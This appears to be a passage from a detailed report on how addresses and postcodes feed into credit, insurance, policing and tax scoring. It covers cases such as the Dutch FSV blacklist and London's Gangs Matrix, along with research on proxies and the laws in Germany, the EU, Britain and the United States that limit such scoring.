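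It is unclear whether any recipient treated someone worse as a result. The junior finance minister, Van Rij (2023), confirmed that he had told parliament the recipients had looked into individual cases and found no consequences. This is weak reassurance because the recipients were checking their own conduct. The evidence on mortgages is a little better. According to answers given to the Tweede Kamer, PwC found only two emails to a bank, apparently to confirm the name on an account, and no other messages to banks or mortgage lenders about people in FSV.

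The authority's own privacy review found problems with FSV in April 2018. More than 5,000 employees had access until May 2019, when the authority cut the number to about 1,300. It switched FSV off on 27 February 2020, after journalists began asking about it, and on the same day deleted the 52% of entries from before 2014. In April 2022 the regulator fined the authority €3.7 million. The largest part, €1 million, was for having no legal basis for FSV, and €750,000 was for keeping incorrect and outdated information, according to EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022).

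### The London Gangs Matrix

London's Metropolitan Police set up the Gangs Matrix in 2012 to record intelligence on alleged gang members. Each of the 32 boroughs had its own version, which fed into a central database of names, dates of birth and home addresses, according to UKAuthority's *ICO slams Met Police over anti gangs database*. Amnesty International's *Trapped in the Matrix* (2018) reported that 3,806 people were listed in October 2017. ITPro's *ICO says Metropolitan Police breached data protection laws with Gangs Matrix* reported that 87% of those on the list belonged to ethnic minorities and 78% were Black.

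After Amnesty raised concerns, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, opened an investigation in October 2017. It accepted that the police had a valid reason to keep such a database, but found in 2018 that they were using it unlawfully. The database didn't properly distinguish victims of crime from offenders, and the police shared it more widely than necessary, according to the ICO's *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix*. Removal from the central database did not always end the suspicion. Police kept informal lists of people who no longer met the criteria and continued to monitor some of them even when intelligence showed that they had left their gangs, as Local Government Lawyer's *ICO says Metropolitan Police have complied with Gangs Matrix enforcement notice* reports.

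Amnesty warned that a listing could affect people's dealings with housing providers, schools and job centres. The commissioner at the time, Elizabeth Denham, said that people needed to know a listing would not damage their chances of getting a home or a job. Neither Amnesty nor Denham gave a count of people who had lost a home or a job this way, so the scale of the harm is unknown.

In the best-documented leak, Newham council in east London emailed an unredacted version of the list, with details of 203 people, to 44 recipients in January 2017. Rival gang members later obtained photographs of it through Snapchat. Some people on the list became victims of violence that year, although the ICO, which fined the council £145,000 in 2019, could not say whether the leak was the cause. The home addresses made such a leak especially dangerous. As in the Dutch case, however, the published findings describe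 addresses as information about the people listed and do not show that police listed anyone because of a postcode.

The force removed 374 people to comply with the ICO's order. In 2022, when the campaign group Liberty brought a legal challenge, the force accepted that its use of the Matrix had been unlawful and agreed to remove more than 1,000 others. It discontinued the database in February 2024.

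### Does a bad record make it harder to find work?

People with bad credit records differ from other people in many ways, so comparing their job prospects proves little. Two teams of economists avoided this problem by studying what happens when credit agencies delete old information, which changes what others can find out about a person's past but not the past itself.

In Sweden, credit agencies delete records of missed payments after about three years. A 2003 change to this rule kept some people's records visible longer than others', depending on when in the year they had missed the payment. *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2018) used this difference to study people who had borrowed from pawnshops. An extra year with a bad record reduced employment by three percentage points and earnings by about $1,000. It also made people more likely to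 be self-employed and less likely to move, which could keep some of them at the address that had counted against them.

*Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2020) found that having a bankruptcy on a credit report did little harm to people's employment in the United States. Credit agencies there remove a bankruptcy after seven years if the person followed a repayment plan, and after ten if the court cancelled the debts. The study compared how credit, employment and earnings changed over time in the two groups. When the bankruptcy disappeared from people's reports, their credit scores rose and they borrowed more. But tax records showed no effect on their employment or earnings, and the margin of error was narrow.

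Both findings may be right. The American bankruptcies were at least seven years old when the agencies deleted them, while the Swedish missed payments were much more recent. Dobbie and colleagues also point out that American employers have many other ways to assess applicants, whereas lenders depend heavily on credit reports. Swedish pawnshop customers may have had fewer other things in their favour.

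In both countries, the records were of debts that people had failed to pay. Refusing someone a loan because of their address does not create such a record, unless the refusal later causes them to miss a payment. So although the Swedish result shows that a bad record can leave someone without a job, it is not evidence that a bad postcode has the same effect.

### When every lender refuses the same people

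A single refusal matters less if the applicant can go elsewhere. Suppose five lenders each refuse 20% of applicants. If their decisions are unrelated, all five will refuse about one applicant in 3,000. If they all buy the same score and use the same threshold, they will all refuse the same 20%.

This problem can arise even if lenders don't share a whole model. Suppose five lenders each build their own, but all mark down the same postcodes, where a fifth of applicants live. Each refuses 50% of applicants from those postcodes and 12.5% of the rest, or 20% overall. Even if their decisions are otherwise unrelated, all five will refuse about one applicant in 160, roughly 20 times as many as if each refused 20% of applicants regardless of postcode. More than 99% of the people they all refuse will live in the marked-down postcodes.

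Researchers call the use of one model by many organisations *algorithmic monoculture*. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that it can make decisions worse overall even if the shared model is more accurate than what each organisation would otherwise have used. Employers who share a model all miss the same good candidate, whom one of them might have spotted using a separate method. In experiments for *Picking on the Same Person?* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues found that training separate models on the same data also tends to concentrate errors on the same people.

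Repeated refusal can be the right outcome. Someone who can't afford a loan is better off if five lenders refuse her than if the fifth agrees. Competition should also help people whom other lenders misjudge, because a lender that finds reliable borrowers in a neglected postcode can make money from them. But it would have to lend there first to find out who repays, and a small lender may not want to take that risk when every score it can buy rates those applicants poorly.

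### Scores as moral judgments

In *Seeing Like a Market* (2017), the sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy argue that a good score is a form of capital, which they call *übercapital*. It brings better prices and opportunities, and these can make a good score easier to keep. Because organisations build scores from records of what people have done, everyone involved tends to regard the results as deserved. Cheap credit appears to be earned through good conduct, so a person without it appears to be at fault.

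A postcode is poor evidence of trustworthiness, since most people don't choose their neighbours and nobody controls how their neighbours behave. But once a postcode has led to a refusal or a low score, the next organisation can easily mistake that result for a record of the person's conduct. The "fraud" box in the Dutch database shows how little it can take to create a misleading record. A computer rule selected a tax return, an official corrected a deduction, and a standard setting in an upload labelled the taxpayer a fraudster.

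Fourcade and Healy offer an interpretation of how scoring works in society, which is hard to test directly. An insurer that charges a 19-year-old driver more isn't accusing him of anything, and he probably knows it. Moral judgment is also older than scoring. Bank managers used to decide for themselves whether a customer seemed respectable, often with open prejudice, and scores were partly an attempt to replace this with evidence. The argument is most persuasive where the label itself is about character, as it is with fraud or gang membership. (The EU's ban on some forms of social scoring reflects a similar concern.)

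### The case for sharing records

Without shared records, someone who has paid every bill for ten years would have to prove herself again to each new lender. The lender might judge her by her age and address instead, as CRIF is accused of doing. Shared records also give borrowers a reason to repay, because a default with one lender can affect their dealings with the rest.

In 2012, Chile's government made credit agencies stop reporting defaults for 2.8 million people, about a fifth of all adults. *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2018) found that borrowing rose by 11.8% among people whose estimated risk fell, but dropped by 6.4% among people whose estimated risk rose because lenders could no longer tell them apart from defaulters. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%. Estimated risk rose most for poorer people who had not defaulted and had little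 borrowing history, a group that privacy rules might be expected to help.

Something similar happened when American states restricted employers' use of credit reports. In *Deleting a Signal*, Bartik and Nelson found that the bans made it harder for Black jobseekers to find work, mainly because employers' other methods of assessment, such as interviews, were less reliable for Black applicants.

There are good reasons to keep sharing records of what people have done, but they don't extend as easily to refusals, enquiries and suspicions, which record what someone else thought or decided. A lender that sees a default on file learns something about the borrower, but one that sees only a refusal learns something about the previous lender's model, and would need to know the reason for the refusal to judge whether it matters.

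### Has anyone traced the whole chain?

In the full chain, a postcode affects a decision, the decision creates a record, and the record leads another organisation to distrust the person. No published study appears to have followed the same people through every step, but researchers and regulators have documented separate parts. An address can affect a credit score, an entry in FSV led to refused payment plans, and visible missed payments reduced employment in Sweden. It is reasonable to infer that the full chain occurs, since nothing in these systems would stop it, but nobody knows how many people it affects.

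The Dutch tax authority had a chance to investigate the first step. From 1998 to 2018 it used another system, the Risico Analyse Model (RAM), which drew on 69 data sources. Staff could use RAM to produce lists of people, and investigators found 1,170 of the resulting spreadsheets. According to the authority's own report, *Effecten RAM-spreadsheets met een selectie op nationaliteit en postcode* (Belastingdienst, 2026), 51 spreadsheets listed people selected by postcode, sometimes together with a house number.

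The authority examined 20 of these postcode lists more closely. It looked for people whose income tax it had later adjusted to their disadvantage, then checked whether there had been a legitimate tax reason to select their returns, such as a questionable deduction. It found one in nearly every case and concluded that the evidence showed no unjustified financial harm. But it could not rule out that the lists had breached people's right to equal treatment, because it could no longer be certain why staff had made them or how they had used them. Its conclusions mention no link between the lists and entries in FSV.

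A postcode may have influenced the decision to check a tax return even when officials also had a legitimate reason to check it. Officials who look harder at one district will find more questionable deductions there, just as police find more crime where they patrol more. The government confirmed to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house of parliament, that the authority did not investigate letters asking people for more information as a separate effect. The tax adjustments that the authority studied would therefore not include anyone whom officials questioned because of their postcode but whose answers they accepted.

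## What does the law allow?

In most countries an organisation may use a person's address unless doing so puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. Since 20 November 2026, section 37a of Germany's data protection act has directly barred address data from the scores it covers, though it covers fewer than its wording suggests.

### Germany's ban on address data

The old rule, section 31, barred scores based solely on address data. A company that wanted to use an address had to tell the customer beforehand and include at least one other input, which could be just the customer's age.

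Section 37a replaces that rule and covers two kinds of score. One predicts a person's behaviour to help someone decide whether to enter, carry out or end a contract with them. The other is a credit agency's estimate of whether a person can and will pay, if it draws on information about debts. The *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) bars both from using address data, age, sex, names, social media data, bank account transactions and sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. According to noyb, most of CRIF's scores in Austria are built on address, age and sex. A score built that way would have no permitted inputs under section 37a.

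The Bundestag's legal affairs committee explained the change in its *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026). It thought the old rule took too little account of the risk of discrimination, and that the word "solely" let companies avoid the rule. Under the new rule, the loan applicant who narrowly missed the threshold because of her area would have got the loan, if the lender had changed nothing else.

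The act doesn't define address data. Allowing lenders to use a district's average income would reopen the loophole that parliament meant to close, because they can find that figure only by looking up where the applicant lives. A lender might still argue that the figure is not an address. The ban probably doesn't affect insurers' regional prices, because having a car stolen is not the customer's own behaviour. The committee also left special rules on risk assessment in insurance unchanged.

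Section 37a also prohibits processing a score for any purpose other than its original one. A shop should therefore not be able to pass a customer's payment score to its recruitment department. The rule restricts the trade in credit data less, because an agency can calculate a new score for each client.

### The industry's objections

Companies objected mainly that the ban would help fraudsters. Bitkom (2026), which represents the digital industry, argued that fraudsters use some addresses, such as large housing complexes and shared addresses, far more than others. In its *Stellungnahme des Verbands der Wirtschaftsauskunfteien (DW) zum geplanten § 37a BDSG*, the credit agencies' association described fraudsters who make several applications within a short time under different names but from one address.

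These are good reasons to check an address, but they have little to do with whether the neighbours repay their loans. The committee's explanation largely meets the objection, because it places automated address matching in online shopping and other established fraud checks outside section 37a. The boundary may still be hard to draw for a model that estimates the chance that a new customer is a fraudster, because that also means predicting behaviour to decide on a contract.

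Bitkom also said that leaving out statistically relevant data could make scores less accurate, and that no specific cases of disadvantaged neighbourhoods had prompted the ban. It wanted parliament to restore the word "solely", and the agencies' association likewise suggested banning only scores based on location alone. Either change would have let a company keep using addresses as long as it used at least one other input.

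### When is a score a decision?

The German ban depends on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law allows it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. The court rejected credit agencies' earlier argument that they only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. Without this rule, the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency could deny having decided anything. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof)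 applies the same test.

The ruling left open how a rejected customer could prove that the score had been decisive, and German courts gave different answers. OLG Nürnberg, an appeal court, held in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) that it was not enough for the score to have possibly influenced the decision. LG Bayreuth, a lower court, presumed in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) that a score was decisive if the company had paid for it, unless someone proved otherwise.

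On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice made it easier for customers to prove that a credit score caused a refusal. According to *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), a court will presume that the score was the cause if the refusal came soon after the agency sent it.

### Where the German ban stops

Section 37a is an exception to Article 22, so it directly binds only companies that need that exception. Germany's data protection authorities confirmed this on 26 November 2026 in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026). They noted that, under the SCHUFA ruling, a national law that set its own conditions for processing particular data would conflict with EU law. CRIF's German company had called parts of an earlier draft contrary to EU law in its lobbying entry, *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit*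 (2024). The authorities' narrow reading makes the ban easier to defend in court, but it also means the ban directly binds fewer companies.

| How the company uses the score | May the score include the address? |
|---|---|
| Software decides, and the company relies on section 37a | No |
| Software decides, and the company says this is necessary for the contract | Not directly barred, but the company must take the ban into account when it judges what data it needs |
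| Software decides, and the customer has explicitly consented | Not directly barred |
| A person decides, and the score does not largely determine the result | Not directly barred, but the company should usually weigh the reasons behind the ban |
| The company matches addresses to detect fraud | Outside section 37a |

The third row supports an argument that the opposition party AfD made in parliament, that the ban would achieve little because borrowers would agree to wider use of their data to get better terms. Borrowers do have that incentive. But consent under the GDPR has to be informed and freely given, and it may be invalid if a lender insists on it for data the lender doesn't need.

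The authorities applied the same standards to online shops in a second decision that day, the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Keine Bonitätsprüfung vor Auswahl der Zahlart (antizipierte Zahlartensteuerung)* (2026). Some shops check a customer's credit first and then show only the payment methods they are willing to offer. The authorities consider this generally unlawful. A shop may check only after the customer has chosen a method that carries a risk of non-payment, such as paying by invoice. Hiding payment methods makes a score harder to challenge, because a customer who never sees an option doesn't know that the shop has refused it.

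### The right to an explanation

In February 2025, an Austrian woman whose phone company had refused to extend her contract won a ruling from the Court of Justice in a case concerning the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over a formula is not enough, but the court suggested that the company could describe how different data would have changed the result. For a postcode, that might mean telling an applicant that she would have scored 25 points more at an average address.

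If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the affected person's interest in an explanation.

The German rulings of October 2026 concerned the same right. One man had received a table of his SCHUFA scores with no explanation. According to Pfitzer, it showed his probability of paying as anywhere from 2.13% to 22.43% in enquiries from the same bank. The appeal court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose more about its weightings. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that the Federal Court of Justice overturned the decisions and sent four cases back to Dresden.

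Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, criticises the court for granting a right to a detailed explanation only after a score has caused a concrete disadvantage, such as a refused loan. Someone who is about to move therefore can't use this right to find out how her new address would affect her score.

Section 37a may help. On request, whoever produces a score must disclose the data and criteria used, the weights of the most influential ones, how meaningful the score is, and who received it. The text doesn't require that the person has already been refused something. But if the section applies only to automated decisions, an agency could reply that no one has yet based a decision on the score. Under a separate new rule, a lender that refuses a consumer loan because of information from a credit agency must tell the applicant so immediately and name the categories of data it considered.

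### Does the EU's ban on social scoring cover score reuse?

The EU's AI Act has banned some forms of social scoring since February 2025, by companies as well as governments. The ban applies to AI systems that evaluate people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The score must also lead to harmful treatment of at least one of two kinds:

- treatment in a social context unrelated to the one in which the data arose
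- treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the person's behaviour.

The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 include a person's address among personal characteristics, so a score based partly on a postcode can fall under the ban. Most ordinary reuse of scores probably falls outside it. A phone company that checks whether a customer has paid other bills, for example, is using payment records to predict payment, so the two contexts are closely related. The guidelines also allow for credit scoring based on relevant financial information. One banned practice they describe is an insurer using irrelevant spending data from a bank to set life insurance premiums. An employer who used AI to reject applicants with poor credit scores would be closer to that example, especially if the job didn't involve handling money.

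The second kind of treatment is harder to apply to a postcode. Refusing a woman a loan because her neighbours default is out of proportion to anything she has done. A lender could answer that it is estimating risk, not punishing her, and that the estimate is accurate on average. The Act's wording doesn't settle which argument should prevail.

The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring is also limited to AI systems. The Dutch tax authority's blacklist was mainly a database that staff filled and searched, yet it could do the same kind of harm. Refusing someone a payment plan because a council had once asked about them resembles the harmful treatment in an unrelated context that the ban describes.

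The Act also bans using only a person's profile or personality traits to predict that they will commit a crime. The ban doesn't stop police from ranking places by expected crime, or from using a tool that also considers a suspect's actual offences, as Durham's did.

The Act allows some uses but classes them as *high-risk*, and requires record-keeping, human oversight and checks for bias in the training data. These uses include credit scoring, decisions about welfare benefits, and pricing for life and health insurance. Motor and home insurance, where insurers use postcodes most, are not on the list. The duties for the listed uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

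### A postcode price under Britain's Equality Act

Britain has no specific rule against using a postcode. A customer who objects to a price would have to rely mainly on the Equality Act 2010. The Act bans *indirect discrimination*, where a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. It gives insurers some freedom to consider age and disability, but has no equivalent exception for race.

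Suppose that group D is an ethnic minority, and that the invented insurer charges £540 in area X and £420 in area Y. The rule is neutral because the insurer applies the same postcode factor to everyone. But it puts group D at a disadvantage, because 80% of the group lives in X and its members pay £72 more on average than other customers. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the Supreme Court held that claimants must show that a rule disadvantages their group but need not explain why.

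The claimant must also suffer the disadvantage herself, which a member of group D does if she lives in X but not if she lives in Y. Since January 2024, someone outside the group has also been able to claim if the rule puts her at substantively the same disadvantage. A white driver in X who pays the same high price as her neighbours may therefore have a case.

The insurer can still win if it proves that the price is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Matching premiums to expected claims is very likely a legitimate aim. The court would then ask whether using the postcode helps to achieve that aim, whether a less harmful method would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the harm.

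Only half of the price gap came from the place itself, so at this stage the claimant could propose the corrected prices as the less harmful method. They halve the gap and bring in the same total. The insurer could reply that the corrected prices are less accurate and would lose it customers in Y. The FCA's finding that expected costs account for most of the gap in real premiums would help the insurer, but it wouldn't decide the case, because the insurers estimated those costs themselves.

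No British court appears to have ruled on a postcode premium in this way. The sums at stake for one driver are small, and she would probably need the insurer's data to answer its defence. Even if she won, the court would have to consider other remedies before awarding damages, unless the insurer had meant to discriminate.

### What British regulators require

The FCA can act without waiting for a customer to sue. Its Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to charge prices that are reasonable for what customers get. Firms must also monitor whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes than others. Under the FCA's guidance, a firm may be breaching its duty to act in good faith if its algorithms build in or amplify bias and produce systematically worse outcomes for some groups, unless it can objectively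 justify the difference.

The Consumer Duty is well suited to postcode pricing because a firm has to examine the results even if it never records ethnicity. But the Duty doesn't require equal prices, and customers can't sue a firm for breaching it. They can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, though one complaint is unlikely to reveal a pattern across thousands of policies.

Police forces and welfare offices must also meet the public sector equality duty, which requires them to consider how their policies affect protected groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken this duty because it had not done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The court did not accept the manufacturer's refusal to reveal details of the software as an excuse. By the same reasoning, a force that bought neighbourhood labels like Durham's would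 have to find out what went into them.

In its guidance, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, tells public bodies to assess an AI system's effects on protected groups before using it and to keep monitoring those effects. Leaving ethnicity out of the inputs doesn't meet that obligation if another input, such as a postcode, produces the same disadvantage.

Britain has also loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company may generally let software make a significant decision alone if it informs the person and offers human review. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as ethnicity, but postcodes don't count as sensitive data.

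### The United States after 2025

American lenders may not deliberately refuse people because they live in a Black neighbourhood. The dispute is over policies that have unequal effects without intent to discriminate. Under the traditional disparate-impact test, a lender must show that such a policy serves a genuine business need, and can still lose if a less discriminatory policy would meet that need.

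In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop giving priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then rewrote its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main law against discrimination in lending. Under the new version, finalised in April 2026, disparate-impact claims can't be brought under the Act. Using a neutral factor as a deliberate proxy for race is still illegal. A lender that chose ZIP codes to avoid Black borrowers would break the rule, but one whose software used ZIP codes because they predicted default probably would not. Most of the models described so far are like the second lender's.

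Housing law is harder to change. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act, which also covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims. In January 2026 the housing department proposed deleting its own regulations on such claims, but the department can't overturn the court's reading of the Act. Residents and campaign groups can still sue, but under the 2015 ruling they must show that a specific policy caused the disparity.

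Some states still enforce broader rules of their own. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims, including one that its lending had unequal effects on Black and Hispanic applicants. Its model had used the average loan default rate at each applicant's college, which, like a postcode feature, judged applicants partly by other people's records.

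States also regulate most insurance, and a few limit the use of location directly. In California, a driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of experience must count for more in car insurance prices than factors such as location. Colorado bans insurers from using outside data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, whether or not they intend to.

Since July 2020, Michigan has barred car insurers from using ZIP codes to set premiums, but they may still use territories. An insurer can draw a different boundary around a driver's street and charge her more for living inside it.

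## What happens when the postcode is removed, and what else helps?

A ban like Germany's removes the address from a model, but other inputs can carry much of the same information. A lender can often work out roughly where an applicant lives from her rent, employer and nearest branch. If people in her district have defaulted more than average, a model trained on past loans without postcodes will put more weight on those inputs.

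In the invented insurance example, members of group D paid £72 more on average than other customers because most of them lived in area X. If the insurer deletes the area from its model and nothing else in a customer's file is related to place, everyone pays £480 and the gap disappears. But suppose one remaining input, such as the garage that services the car, indicates the right area 80% of the time. After retraining, customers whose garage indicates X pay £516 and the rest pay £444, so the gap between the groups falls to £26.

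| Pricing method | Gap between groups | Average difference between price and expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the area | £72 | £32 |
| The insurer deletes the area and nothing replaces it | £0 | £68 |
| The insurer deletes the area but the garage partly replaces it | £26 | £56 |
| Discrimination-free pricing | £36 | £50 |

Deleting the postcode makes prices much less accurate here because it also hides the £60 that living in X really adds to a customer's claims. Discrimination-free pricing keeps that £60, so its gap is larger than the one in the third row.

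### Testing whether the postcode is still there

An auditor can test whether the remaining inputs reveal the postcode by training a second model to predict each customer's area from them. With ten areas of equal size, random guessing would be right 10% of the time. If the second model is right 40% of the time, the inputs still contain a lot of information about place. The auditor should then check whether the main model uses that information, for example by comparing the scores of people with the same payment record whom the second model assigns to different areas.

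This test needs only addresses, which most organisations already have. Testing for ethnicity is harder. British financial firms don't always hold the data on protected characteristics they would need to check their algorithms, according to the Financial Services Consumer Panel's *Financial Services firms' personal data use*. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city of Rotterdam said it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

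*Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) reports the same kind of test on other traits. The researchers removed sensitive traits from several datasets and, in one case, also removed the inputs most strongly correlated with those traits. A second model could still predict the traits well from the remaining data, and the removal made the main models less accurate.

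If records from a mostly Black city mention its streets, a model can guess that a person is Black just by recognising the city, so a test of whether records reveal race can end up measuring whether they reveal location. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), which examines charging decisions made without knowledge of the arrested person's race, therefore also measures how well a model predicts race within each jurisdiction. It leaves out jurisdictions with fewer than ten records, where the results would be mostly noise.

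Names can reveal race almost as well without an address as with one. *STRATA* reports that adding location and local income to a model that used only names raised its accuracy by just 2.8 percentage points. Few lenders would put a name into a credit model, but this suggests that someone who sees the name on an application form could still guess the applicant's ethnicity with the address blacked out.

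### Experiments that removed inputs

In *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026), race was the third most important predictor in a pricing model, after age and years of education. Leaving race out reduced the average price gap between Black and white customers but didn't eliminate it, and hardly changed the gap between white customers and those in the "other" category.

The most relevant experiment on policing studied software that recommends where officers should patrol. In *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management*, Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues (2024) measured how much each input helped predict crime and how closely it tracked the race or ethnicity of an area's residents. They removed inputs that scored too high on both, retrained the model and repeated the process. They most often removed the local poverty rate, the share of rented homes and median income.

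Accuracy did not change significantly in any of the four cities the researchers studied. (One sentence in the results states the opposite, but it conflicts with the abstract and the sentence after it, so it is probably a mistake.) After each removal, the remaining inputs often became much more important, sometimes enough for the researchers to remove them too. As in the insurance example, the remaining inputs can rebuild what was removed, so a single round of deletion can leave a substitute in place. The researchers left equalising patrols between racial groups to later work, so the experiment doesn't establish that officers would have gone anywhere different. Two of the five researchers worked for SoundThinking, which sells the software.

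A lender can prevent a model from rebuilding the postcode's information from other inputs by not retraining it. In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024) tested credit models for unequal treatment of men and women. Most passed once gender was left out, but some of the more complex ones still failed. They then *neutralised* one input, giving every applicant the same value for it while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This could be enough for a model to pass with little loss of accuracy.

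For postcodes, this would mean scoring everyone as if they lived in an average area. The other inputs would keep the same weights, so they couldn't substitute for the postcode. But the lender would underestimate the average risk in areas where more people default, and the other inputs would still carry any information about place that they already contained.

Using larger areas is a milder option that leaves fewer people judged by a handful of neighbours, but it doesn't help much if whole regions differ. The Brazilian credit model used postal areas larger than a neighbourhood, and Vilarino and Vicente still found that an area's racial make-up could replace its code.

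### Michigan and California

Michigan's ban on ZIP codes in car insurance is the clearest real-world test of removing postcodes while still allowing other geographic data. The Markup's *How We Investigated Car Insurance Loopholes in Michigan* (2024) examined the state's seven largest car insurers. Allstate replaced ZIP codes with a grid of 78,015 squares and State Farm with one of 176,688. Allstate calculated the new rates from the old ZIP code rates so that customers' prices wouldn't jump. Where neighbouring squares had sharply different rates, the border between them followed a ZIP code boundary in 84% of cases.

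For two insurers, the journalists could compare who lived in the most expensive fifth of territories before and after the ban.

| Insurer | Black residents, before | Black residents, after | White residents, before | White residents, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allstate | 67% | 69% | 19% | 28% |
| Liberty Mutual | 74% | 76% | 26% | 41% |

The difference between Black and white residents narrowed, but only because more white residents now lived in the most expensive fifth of territories. Even this may be weak evidence about prices, because the fifths contain equal numbers of territories, not people. Redrawing the map can therefore move residents into the top fifth without changing what they pay.

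Liberty Mutual was the only insurer to move to larger areas, from ZIP codes to whole counties. Its adjustment for Wayne County, which includes Detroit, was 50% above its state median, while Allstate's typical adjustment for Detroit was more than double Allstate's state median. Using larger areas probably reduced the penalty for living in Detroit, though the two companies' rates may differ for other reasons.

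Average premiums fell by 18% after the reform, both across Michigan and in Detroit, according to Rosanes's *Report finds Michigan auto insurance rates remain high despite reform law*. Detroit's average fell from $6,314 in 2019 to $5,146, and was about twice the state average both times. The same law also ended compulsory unlimited medical cover, as Poverty Solutions' *Despite cost dip, Michigan auto insurance still high with persistent racial disparities* (2021) explains, so the fall is not good evidence that the ZIP code ban lowered premiums.

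The insurers replied that their prices reflect claims, an explanation the journalists did not test. Insurers also blamed crowded roads, but The Markup's *Michigan's Fair and Reasonable Reforms Allowed Car Insurers to Charge More* (2024) found that the disparity remained within the most densely populated areas. In Auto Club's densest territories, over 70% of Black residents lived in the most expensive parts, compared with about 25% of white residents. Density alone therefore can't explain the pattern, although theft or repair costs still might.

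California limits how much location can count instead of banning a particular code. Insurance Journal (2001) reported an insurers' federation's claim that ending the use of ZIP codes could have drastically raised rates for good drivers in 51 of the state's 58 counties. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog cites a 1994 study by the state's insurance department that predicted no substantial increases for good drivers if territory stopped being the main factor. Both predictions came from sides with an interest in the answer.

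Checking insurers' figures also had some effect. Journalists found that USAA charged 18% more, and Nationwide 14% more, in poor minority neighbourhoods than in whiter ones with similarly high accident costs. According to an article republished by Consumer Watchdog, California's regulator found that the companies had made "some subjective determinations" for certain ZIP codes and had them adjust their rates. The regulator said the changes would largely erase the disparities, but could not say how much individual premiums would change.

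### Why banning a signal can backfire

Several American states have restricted employers' use of credit reports, partly because Black applicants have lower credit scores on average. Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, estimate that these bans reduced Black jobseekers' job-finding rate by three percentage points. Black workers who got jobs were also four points more likely to lose them involuntarily. This was mainly because interviews and other screening methods were about 60% noisier for Black applicants than for white applicants.

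An employer with imperfect evidence about someone will sensibly combine it with what it knows about people like her:

estimate = w × individual evidence + (1 − w) × group average

The weight *w* rises with the reliability of the evidence. Suppose that Black and white applicants are equally skilled on average, that credit reports are equally reliable for both, and that interviews are 60% noisier for Black applicants. Suppose also that for white applicants, credit reports and interviews each have as much noise as there is variation in skill. The employer hires anyone whose estimated skill is at least one standard deviation above average.

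| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the group average, with credit reports | 33% | 42% |
| Weight on the group average, without them | 50% | 72% |
| Share hired, with credit reports | 11% | 9.5% |
| Share hired, without them | 8% | 3% |

Without credit reports, the employer's estimates cluster around the average, so fewer people stand out, especially among Black applicants. A real employer would probably lower its standard to fill its vacancies, but the ban would still affect the groups differently. According to *Deleting a Signal*, the effect of a ban depends on how precise the banned information is compared with the alternatives, and not necessarily on which group has the worse average.

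People with money problems seem to have done better. Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021), in *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?*, studied jobseekers who had recently been unable to meet essential expenses. The bans raised their job-finding rate by about 28%, which the researchers equate to finding work about seven weeks sooner. The researchers found no significant change for other jobseekers, but couldn't rule out losses large enough to cancel the gains. Their sample included too few Black jobseekers in the affected states to check Bartik and Nelson's result. *Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans*, however, casts doubt on whether the bans had their intended effects, even for the people they were meant to help.

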